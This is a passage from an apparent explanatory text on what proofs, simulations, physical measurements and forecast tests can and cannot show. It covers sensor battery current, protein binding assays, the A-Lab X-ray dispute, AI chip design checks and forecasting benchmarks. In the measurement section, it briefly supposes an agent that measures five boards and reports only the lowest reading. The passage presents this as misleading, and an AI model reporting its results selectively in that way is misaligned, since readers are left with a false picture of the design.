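Developers can use the same method to prove that a program has a certain property. The proof about con-leche is one example, and de Moura describes Aeneas, a tool that lets developers use Lean to verify Rust programs. Such a proof covers only the property it states, so a program that has been proved never to crash may still give wrong answers. The guarantee may also hold only for inputs up to a set size.

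Suppose an agent proves that the greenhouse sensor's software never writes outside its memory while its log holds up to 4,096 readings. The proof covers every possible sequence of temperatures up to that length, far more than anyone could test. But with a reading every ten minutes, the log will pass 4,096 on the 29th day. The proof doesn't cover longer logs, so the software might then keep working or overwrite its own settings.

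The agent could make the software delete the oldest reading once the log is full, then prove that the log never exceeds the limit. Or it could try to prove that the software is safe with an empty log and that adding a reading always keeps it safe, which would cover logs of any length.

A limited guarantee can take a longer proof than a general one. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared news of a Lean proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds for zeros whose imaginary part is no larger than 100 million. That proof took 240 million lines, including comments and blank lines, and 240,000 processor hours, while the 76,000-line proof covers every zero.

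Someone still has to decide what to prove about a program. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a requirement that a form display a warning prominently. "Prominent" is hard to define mathematically, so he would let an agent judge whether the warning meets the requirement and record its reasons and evidence. An automated check can confirm that the record exists and quotes the evidence accurately, but not that the reasoning is sound. Matsakis also expects developers to skip a proof when it would cost more than the mistake it might prevent.

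## What do building and measuring a thing add to simulation?

Tests and proofs can show that the greenhouse sensor's software does what it should, but not how much current the soldered board draws. An agent can simulate the board by running a program that calculates its behaviour from equations and assumed values for each part. The simulation shows only what those equations and values imply, so finding out whether they describe the board correctly requires building it and measuring it.

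### Sixty microamperes instead of twenty

Suppose the company adds a small radio that sends each reading to the grower's phone, and accepts that owners must replace the coin cell once a year. In the agent's simulation of the new board, the sensor draws 5 microamperes while it sleeps. Every ten minutes it transmits for one second at 9,000 microamperes, which adds an average of 15 microamperes and brings the average total to 20.

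An engineer then builds the board and measures an average of 60. The cell holds 220 milliampere-hours, or 220,000 microampere-hours, so its expected life is:

Predicted: 220,000 / 20 = 11,000 hours, or about 458 days

Measured: 220,000 / 60 = 3,667 hours, or about 153 days

The cell will last five months instead of fifteen. The extra 40 microamperes flow through a 75,000-ohm resistor that connects one of the processor's pins to the 3-volt supply. In the simulation, the software disconnects this resistor whenever the sensor sleeps, but the real software leaves it connected.

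A fuller simulation that ran the real software on the simulated board would have caught the mistake. It would have missed a film of soldering flux that conducts slightly in damp air, unless someone had thought to include it. The measured current includes the effects of both, along with anything else draining that board on that day, even if nobody thought of it.

The meter would show 60 whether the resistor or the flux was the cause, so the engineer has to look for the cause herself. Once she finds the resistor, the agent can add it to the simulation and test repairs there, which is much faster than building a new board for each one.

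### The parts of a measurement

An agent can carry out a large part of a measurement itself. In the sensor test, the parts divide like this:

| Part | In the sensor test | What the agent may do | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | The board on the bench | Choose it and order it | How that board behaves |
| Instrument | A current meter | Choose the settings and start it | What the meter shows |
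| Calibration | Comparing the meter with a known current | Calculate a correction | The size of the known current |
| Controls | Readings with a known right answer | Choose them | Whether the meter gives that answer |
| Repeats | Five boards instead of one | Decide how many | How much the boards differ |
| Interpretation | "The cell will last 153 days" | All of it | Nothing |

Any part of the measurement can go wrong, even with a good meter. If the engineer reads the display between transmissions, she will see 45 microamperes, the current the sensor draws while asleep, which would give a battery life of 204 days. To get the correct figure of 60 days, she has to average the current over at least one full ten-minute cycle.

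If the meter reads 10% low, it will show 54 instead of 60, and the calculated life will rise to 170 days. Calibration corrects this by comparing the meter's reading with a known current. Controls catch cruder faults. The meter should show zero with nothing attached, and 30 with a 100,000-ohm resistor across 3 volts. If it shows 40 with nothing attached, the extra reading comes from a fault in the meter, and the board may be fine.

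Measuring several boards helps to distinguish a bad design from a bad specimen. If all five boards draw about 60 microamperes, the fault is probably in the design or the software. If four draw 20 and one draws 60, the fault is probably in how that one was assembled. An agent that measured all five and reported only the lowest reading would mislead readers about the design, even though the reading was genuine.

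Interpretation needs the most care, because the agent can do all of it without touching the board. Even the division above assumes that the cell's rated charge is correct.

### Proteins that look right

Protein designers face the same choice between calculating and measuring. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape from the sequence and give a confidence score that estimates the prediction's accuracy. Designers often generate thousands of candidates and make only those with high scores, because a score costs far less than a laboratory test.

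LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested this practice on lanmodulin, a natural protein that binds rare-earth metals. They wanted versions that bind terbium and dysprosium with different strengths, which would help separate the two metals for use in magnets. They compared three ways of choosing designs. In the first, they generated about 10,000 candidates and kept 93 with the help of structural confidence scores. In the second, a model generated the protein's sequence and shape together around the metal. In the third, they used a model they had trained on binding measurements from about 2,500 other proteins.

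For every design, the researchers bought the DNA, produced and purified the protein, and put a known amount into small wells. They then added metal in steps and recorded a signal from the bound protein after each one. From the resulting curve they estimated the dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration of free metal at which half of the protein has metal bound to it. In the simplest case, with free metal at concentration M:

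share bound = M / (M + K)

A low K therefore means tight binding. If K is 3 micromolar, a quarter of the protein is bound at 1 micromolar of free metal and three quarters at 9 micromolar. The researchers counted a protein as a binder if its K for terbium was 3 micromolar or less, because their test could not reliably measure weaker binding. They also ran control proteins in every experiment.

| How the designs were chosen | Designs | Produced enough protein | Bound terbium | Share of those produced (95% interval) |
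|---|---|---|---|---|
| High structural confidence | 93 | 90 | 15 | 16.7% (10.4 to 25.7) |
| Sequence and shape generated together | 104 | 76 | 47 | 61.8% (50.6 to 71.9) |
| Model trained on measured binding | 100 | 96 | 80 | 83.3% (74.6 to 89.5) |

The group with the highest confidence scores did worst, and the group with the lowest did best. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The percentages exclude designs that did not produce enough protein, which affects the middle group most. As a share of all designs, the results are 16%, 45% and 80%.

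Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative machine learning for protein design* that a protein can take several shapes, and that a design for a particular activity may have to account for more than one of them. A high score for a single static shape would be weak evidence about the others.

Some of the gap has other causes. The researchers used different methods to generate the three groups of designs as well as to choose them, and some methods stayed closer to a natural protein that already worked. Most of the trained model's data came from variants of lanmodulin, so it had a large advantage on this protein and might do poorly on an unrelated one. LoPrete and Jeremić acknowledge both limits. They work for Aether Biomachines, which builds the trained model and has not released the measurements or the analysis code, so outsiders cannot check their reading of the curves.

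The differences were smaller for the actual aim, which was separating the two metals. The median design from the trained model bound one metal 1.70 times as tightly as the other, compared with 1.42 times for the designs with high structural confidence and 1.26 times for natural relatives of lanmodulin.

The trained model's predictions are calculations too. Its advantage came from earlier measurements of the right property, which contained information about binding that a database of protein shapes lacks. Its predictions can still be wrong if a search keeps altering a protein until the predicted binding looks excellent, because the search may find errors in the model instead of good proteins. LoPrete and Jeremić limited the number of rounds for this reason, and the same danger arises with learned simulators of software environments. A protein chosen because of such an error would fail the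 laboratory test, because the metal would not bind to it.

### Scores that do predict success

*Confident and Wrong* is weaker evidence against confidence scores than its title suggests. The researchers never made the roughly 9,900 designs their filter rejected. If only 2% of those would have bound terbium, the filter was useful, even though most of the designs it accepted failed.

The scores also distinguished binders from non-binders in one of the three groups. A standard measure is how often a randomly chosen binder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binder. A useless score gives 50%. Among the designs from the trained model, the overall structural confidence score ranked the binder higher 85% of the time, compared with 52% and 53% in the other two groups. The figures for the trained model's own predictions were between 79% and 92%. In the group chosen for high confidence, all of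 the scores were high, which left little room for binders and non-binders to score differently.

A fairer test needs proteins that nobody has already filtered by score. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a large public set of proteins that researchers had designed to bind other proteins and had tested in the laboratory without first applying AlphaFold's scores. For each target, the study took the 1% of designs with the highest scores and counted the confirmed binders. High scores did pick out binders, and some newer predictors worked well on most targets, but none was best on all of them.

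Different predictors also found largely different binders. Selecting every design that at least one predictor ranked in its top 1% recovered many more binders for several targets, while requiring agreement among several predictors missed most of them. A laboratory that can run more tests would therefore do better to combine each predictor's top-ranked designs than to test only those on which several predictors agree.

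A score can be valuable even when most of the designs it ranks highly fail. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 10,000 candidates bind the target. A laboratory that tests 100 at random has only about a one in five chance of finding a binder. If the 100 with the highest scores include five binders, the score has improved the yield 25-fold. But 95 of those 100 designs still fail, and 15 binders remain among the untested candidates.

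### A robot laboratory and its X-ray patterns

LoPrete and Jeremić interpreted their own measurements, whereas software interpreted most of the measurements at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The software's interpretations became the subject of a long dispute.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders. Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, grind the product and place it in an X-ray machine. Two machine-learning models identify the compounds present from the X-ray pattern, and another program checks the result by fitting a calculated pattern to the measured one. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, the system tries a new recipe. In 17 days it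 tried 353 recipes, and about 30% of them produced their targets.

The method relies on the regular layers of atoms in a crystal. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart at an angle θ, where:

λ = 2d sin θ

At the often-used wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, X-rays reflect at 14.87 degrees from layers of atoms 3.00 ångströms apart and at 14.82 degrees from layers 3.01 ångströms apart. Each compound produces a set of such reflections. Compounds with similar arrangements of atoms can produce almost the same set, and a mixture produces several overlapping sets.

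The A-Lab also had no measured X-ray patterns of its targets, so its software used patterns calculated from predicted crystal structures. Although the X-ray measurements came from outside the system, the patterns they had to match came from a simulation.

The paper as first published reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. In 2024 Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists, reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated fitting unreliable and argued that the predictions ignored disorder. In a predicted crystal, two metals may each have fixed positions, while in the real powder they share positions at random. The disordered version is often a compound that chemists already know.

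In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and upheld 36. They found the other four inconclusive because the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The team also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

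In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, Widdowson and Kurlin (2025) used a fast geometric comparison to find near-duplicates of the A-Lab's materials in two large databases. These matches are weaker evidence against the materials' novelty than they may appear, because the method ignores which elements the atoms are. A near-duplicate can therefore be a different compound with the same arrangement of atoms. One of the databases was also the source of the A-Lab's targets, so matches there are expected.

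The X-ray data may have been sound and the software's reading of them wrong. This fits the four inconclusive compounds, where the software reported a success that the pattern could not support. It also helps explain how the correction was possible, since the patterns still existed and people could reread them two years later.

But the manual reading agreed with the software on 36 of 40 compounds, so by the team's own standard the software was usually right. The other four results were inconclusive. The A-Lab may have made those compounds, and a different kind of measurement could settle whether it did. The manual reading is also limited evidence because the team that built the laboratory did it, although outside reviewers then assessed it.

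Having people read the data does not end the argument either. Leeman's group and the A-Lab team looked at the same X-ray patterns and reached very different conclusions, partly because they disagreed about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target, while the critics regarded many of those as known materials. More X-rays would not resolve that dispute, because it is about the specification.

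The claim of novelty failed for a simpler reason. An X-ray pattern can identify the compound in the powder, but researchers have to search earlier work to check whether anyone has made it before.

### From a circuit description to a layout

A company can build a circuit board for a few hundred dollars, so it is practical to test a design by building the board and measuring it. But a faulty chip can cost millions of dollars and delay a product by months, according to *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026). Chip designers therefore run a series of cheaper checks before having a chip made.

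The designer or an agent describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog. A simulator runs the description on chosen inputs, and a test program compares the outputs with the expected ones. Like software tests, these tests can miss a fault that none of the chosen inputs triggers.

*Formal equivalence checking* covers the inputs that the tests leave out by comparing the design with a reference that engineers already trust. The checking program feeds the same inputs to both designs and adds a small circuit that outputs 1 if their results differ. A satisfiability solver then searches for any input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that there is none, the designs are equivalent. This can work even for the 64-bit adder with its 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, because the solver analyzes the logic instead of trying each pair. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark that uses such a check, notes that for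 circuits with memory the proof holds only for input sequences up to a set length.

Youngman and colleagues report that 44.2% of designs that passed their simulation tests failed equivalence checking. The figure comes from *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), but it applies only to one old model, GPT-4-Turbo, on one set of 50 small circuits that average 46 lines of code each.

The rate of false passes varies widely even within *RealBench*. Jin and colleagues built a harder set of 60 circuits from real projects, with tests that ran every line of the reference design. GPT-4-Turbo passed the tests in 9.4% of attempts but the equivalence check in only 4.4%, so more than half of its passes were false by this standard. For o1-preview, a stronger model, both figures were 13.3%, so the equivalence check rejected none of the circuits that passed the tests. A correct circuit can fail the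 check if it differs from the reference only where the specification leaves the choice open.

A chip design that computes the right results must still work as a physical object. Signals take time to pass through a chip, and at 1.48 gigahertz each clock cycle lasts 0.68 nanoseconds. If a signal arrives later than that, the chip may store the wrong value. An ordinary logic simulation leaves these delays out, so engineers use the factory's data on its transistors and wires to calculate them separately.

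Two further checks apply to the *layout*, the drawing the factory will follow. A design-rule check looks for shapes the factory can't reliably make, such as wires too close together. A layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the drawing connects the same components as the intended circuit.

*CktFormalizer* (2026) gives more recent figures for these later stages. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol designed a standard set of circuits, and 74% of the designs passed simulation. Of those, 78% to 97% passed each later check, depending on the check. These checks included layout and a new simulation of the finished gates. So even with a much newer model, more than a fifth of the designs that passed simulation failed at least one later check.

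*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which 604 participants used language models to write Verilog, which most of them had never written before. Only 22 of the 108 teams got through all four stages. Two winning designs passed both layout checks with no violations and went to the factory with nine others that mentors and professional engineers had finished. The paper gives one winner's power use as 5.68 milliwatts, but this is an estimate from the layout because there was no chip yet to measure.

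### Programmable hardware

After laying out a chip and before manufacturing it, engineers can try the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure by loading a file. The design then runs on real electronics, usually far faster than in a simulator, so engineers can test it with real software, memory and cables.

VerCore and Redwood, two AI-designed processors from 2026, show what building and measuring add to simulation. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete layout for VerCore in 12 hours. The agent checked the processor by running programs on it in simulation and comparing the results with those of a trusted reference simulator. VerCore's speed of 1.48 gigahertz is also a calculation. It relies on an academic kit that models a 7-nanometre class of manufacturing, according to TechSpot's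 *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026). The kit predicts how such transistors behave and is not one factory's data. In spring 2026 VerCore had run only in simulation, and an FPGA demonstration was planned for July.

The same team's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes how a new version of the agent produced a larger design, an accelerator for AI models, and fitted it to an FPGA. The paper also mentions an objection to the first project, that public designs for similar processors may have been in the models' training data.

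Architect Labs' Redwood is also an accelerator for AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and *Redwood* (2026) reports that an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the circuit description, tests and formal proofs. A version of Redwood runs language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA. This is much stronger evidence that the logic works than a simulation would be, because a language model performs an enormous number of operations for each word.

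The company's headline claim is that Redwood would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using about 47% less power. But Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that only the Nvidia figures were measured on a finished chip. The company ran Redwood at 250 megahertz on the FPGA and used measurements from there to estimate how a version made in a Samsung factory would perform. An FPGA has different transistors and wiring from the final chip, so tests on it can confirm the logic but can only help predict the speed and power.

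Even FPGA tests are scarce compared with simulations. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents produced 29 candidate processors, simulated 27, prepared six for an FPGA and ran two on the board. They ran 115 simulations in total and four tests on the board. A consistent error in the simulator would therefore influence nearly all of the agents' choices before a hardware test could reveal it.

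### Silicon

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes Enlightenment-1, a processor that an AI method derived from examples of inputs and correct outputs. A factory made the chip, and it runs Linux. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* is therefore wrong to say that no AI-designed chip exists in silicon, although VerCore itself does not. The method behind Enlightenment-1 was not a language model and worked nothing like VerCore's agent, so its success is not evidence about VerCore.

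People have also made and measured radio chips designed by AI. In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published high-frequency circuits whose metal structures came from a deep-learning method. The shape of the metal in such a circuit determines how signals pass through it, so small differences between the drawing and the finished metal can change the result. The group measured the finished chips, which tested the predictions in a way an FPGA could not, because an FPGA reproduces a circuit's logic but not its shape.

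Human teams often fail at this stage too. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with the first version from the factory, down from 14.4% in 2024. Nearly all the rest had to correct the design and pay to have the chip made again, after simulations and other checks had not revealed the problem.

The 5% comes from a survey, not a count of chips. Siemens sells software for checking chip designs, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports 604 participants, including people who work on FPGAs, and warns against treating the results as evidence of causes. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that the answers depend on the respondent's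 position in the project. The fall since 2024 may partly reflect more complicated chips, and the survey does not show that AI-written designs caused it. Needing a second version doesn't mean the first was useless, since one fault among thousands of working functions can be enough to require one.

Circuit boards are easier to correct than chips, but their first versions also often fail. VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* reports an estimate by Quilter, which sells AI software for laying out boards, that only about 10% of first versions work correctly. Quilter's own software laid out a computer with 843 parts that started on the first attempt. That result and the three Anthropic prototypes that needed no circuit fixes suggest that AI systems can sometimes beat that rate. However, companies are more likely to publicise their successes, and nobody has reported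 how many other boards these companies tried.

Starting up is also a fairly easy test. It shows that the power supply, processor and memory work together on that board at room temperature. An engineer can test the same afternoon whether the board still starts in an oven or a freezer, but some faults appear only after years of use.

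## What does waiting for the outcome of a forecast show?

If a generative system gives a probability that a greenhouse sensor will still be running on its first coin cell in two years, and someone records that probability now, the system can't have found the answer in its training data, in search results or in a file that a tester left open by mistake, because the answer doesn't exist yet. A test on past events, by contrast, works only if the answers stay hidden from the system.

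The event itself has to be in the future, not just its announcement. A company's sales figures for last quarter exist for weeks before it publishes them, and an employee may have mentioned them online. The forecaster must also be unable to change the forecast afterwards. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a test in which agents first publish a code calculated from their forecasts and a secret number. The code hides the forecasts, so rival agents can't copy them. After the deadline, the agents reveal their forecasts and secret numbers, and anyone can recalculate the codes to confirm that the forecasts haven't changed.

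### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves the forecast wrong. A scoring rule instead measures how close the probability was to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

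In an invented example, Ana and Ben answer three questions:

| Question | Answer | Ana's forecast | Brier | Log | Ben's forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on Tuesday? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Will the train be late? | No | 20% | 0.04 | −0.22 | 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Will the home team win? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
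| Mean | | | 0.10 | −0.36 | | 0.28 | −0.84 |

Ben did better on two of the three questions, but his confident mistake about the match outweighed that advantage. That one match decided which of them looks like the better forecaster, because if the home team had lost, Ben's mean Brier score would have been 0.01 and Ana's 0.16.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose Ana believes that the probability of "yes" is q but reports p. She expects a Brier score of (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q, which gives an average of:

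q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. The expected logarithmic score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also best when p = q. The two rules differ most on extreme mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

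Honest forecasts have the best expected score, but not always the best chance of coming first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system forecasting the politics of 2025 before the US election of November 2024. An honest system would have averaged over both possible winners. A system that treated one winner as certain would have done badly about half the time, but otherwise it could have topped the leaderboard. So the leader among many entries has probably had some luck.

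Many tests also report *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues show how this measure can penalise a useful forecast. Suppose 100 cardinals are about to elect one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but she knew more. The Brier score, on which lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at 0.0085 for her and 0.0099 for the other forecaster.

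### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and d is the true difference between their mean Brier scores. The difference varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of s. The number of independent questions a test needs is about:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the forecasters are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.10, n is 28², or 784. At one question a day, that takes more than two years. For a difference of 0.005, n is 3,136.

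Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions an agent needs to show that its forecasts are better than the odds on a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events. It needs 1,392 questions if its advantage is 0.01 and 348 if its advantage is 0.02. These numbers are higher because they assume that the agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points on evenly balanced questions, which makes s equal to 0.15. They also test for a difference in only one direction, which lowers the numbers somewhat.

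The formula assumes that each question provides separate evidence. If the questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For example, 784 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 280 independent ones.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races with those of Polymarket, a prediction market, on the day before the vote. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and Good Judgment sells their forecasts. If the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters' mean Brier score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better), a gap of 0.015. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The result of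 that one race could therefore change either score by more than 0.015.

The superforecasters had also given the Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. A single correct judgement, that the party would do better nationally than traders expected, could explain much of this success. If so, the 16 races are closer to one or two independent tests than to 16.

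### AI systems against human forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing test that asks AI systems new questions and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a difference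 at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems was between 14% and 16%.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and that 57 of the market questions in that set have since been settled. The AI systems answered later questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220, a gap of 0.0047 between them. If the difference between their scores on each question had a standard deviation of 0.10, confirming that gap would take about 3,500 questions that both had answered.

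Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the old human forecasts for another reason, because the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, while earlier experiments found that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

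Systems can also do well on market questions by copying the recent market price that the test shows them. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench had also run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and Epoch AI notes that 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. The baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market. These baseline results don't show how the leading systems work, which use more research and several models.

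Early rankings can be unstable too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board, which covers only dataset questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by having ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI systems, called bots. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is:

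100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome, so this is the difference between two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for a team of the ten best bots:

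| Season | Bots' mean score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is close to a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. But that figure implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could still be modestly better. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots to the team made its forecasts much worse.

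Bots have done at least as well in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that makes one of those bots, but a year earlier he had written that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

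Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Waiting can never fully answer such a question, because only one party wins. If the Democrats lose, the forecast of what would have followed their victory can't be scored. If they win, nobody sees what the market would have done if they had lost.

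### Tests on past events

Researchers often avoid the wait with a *backtest*, in which a system answers questions as if it were an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the correct answers can leak.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher who compiled a backtest in 2025 from questions that already had answers could include this one only because the answer was no. A system that knew when the test was compiled could work this out without any skill at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

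Search engines leak information about later events in a less obvious way. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, the results included pages about US politics. The date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, so the ranking probably reflected later events even where the pages were old. Some of the pages also had the wrong date.

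A model's stated training cutoff is not a reliable limit either. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers told it the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since reports of a possible meeting had appeared in October.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier questions as a warning sign. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. They then split the questions by date, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier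 half. A model's training data is a better guide to the world shortly after its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions it includes.

They also calculate how much a partial leak can help. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome:

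leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

A leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the forecast without the leak was 40% and the event happened, the Brier score is 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09. At w = 0.3, the score falls by 51%.

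Backtests can still be useful if researchers have something to compare them with. They can look for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually without leakage. They can also compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on pairs of matching models, one of which they had trained on leaked answers. They detected the leak and found none in the clean model. They then found a sign of leakage in one leading model, and no significant leakage in five others that the simple comparison would have made suspect. The methods could have missed a small leak.

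### Checks before the outcome

Contradictions between forecasts can be found without waiting for the outcome. For example, a bridge can't be more likely to open by June than by December, and the chance of both rain and a late train can't be higher than the chance of rain. Paleka and colleagues remark that language models are not very consistent in this sense.

When a system's forecasts are inconsistent, better forecasts exist. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and, in a separate session, gives a 50% chance that she does not win. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 120%. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 60% and 40%. If she wins, this lowers the sum of the two Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.34 to 0.32. If she doesn't, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The corrected pair scores better either way, so the system could improve its forecasts before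 the election.

Consistency doesn't show that the corrected forecasts are accurate. A system that first gave 60% and 40% would have passed the check, and so would one that gave 1% and 99%, though at least one of these pairs must be far from the best estimate. The check can't reveal an error that both forecasts share. It uses only the system's own forecasts, so it isn't an outside check, even if a separate program does the arithmetic.

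### Unclear answers and long waits

An ambiguous forecast question can remain unsettled even after the outcome is known. Suppose someone asks whether a greenhouse sensor will run for two years on one cell. In the second winter it stops on the coldest night and starts again at noon. One person may record a failure and another a success, because the question did not specify in advance whether an interruption counted as a failure. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in ways that were mistaken or controversial.

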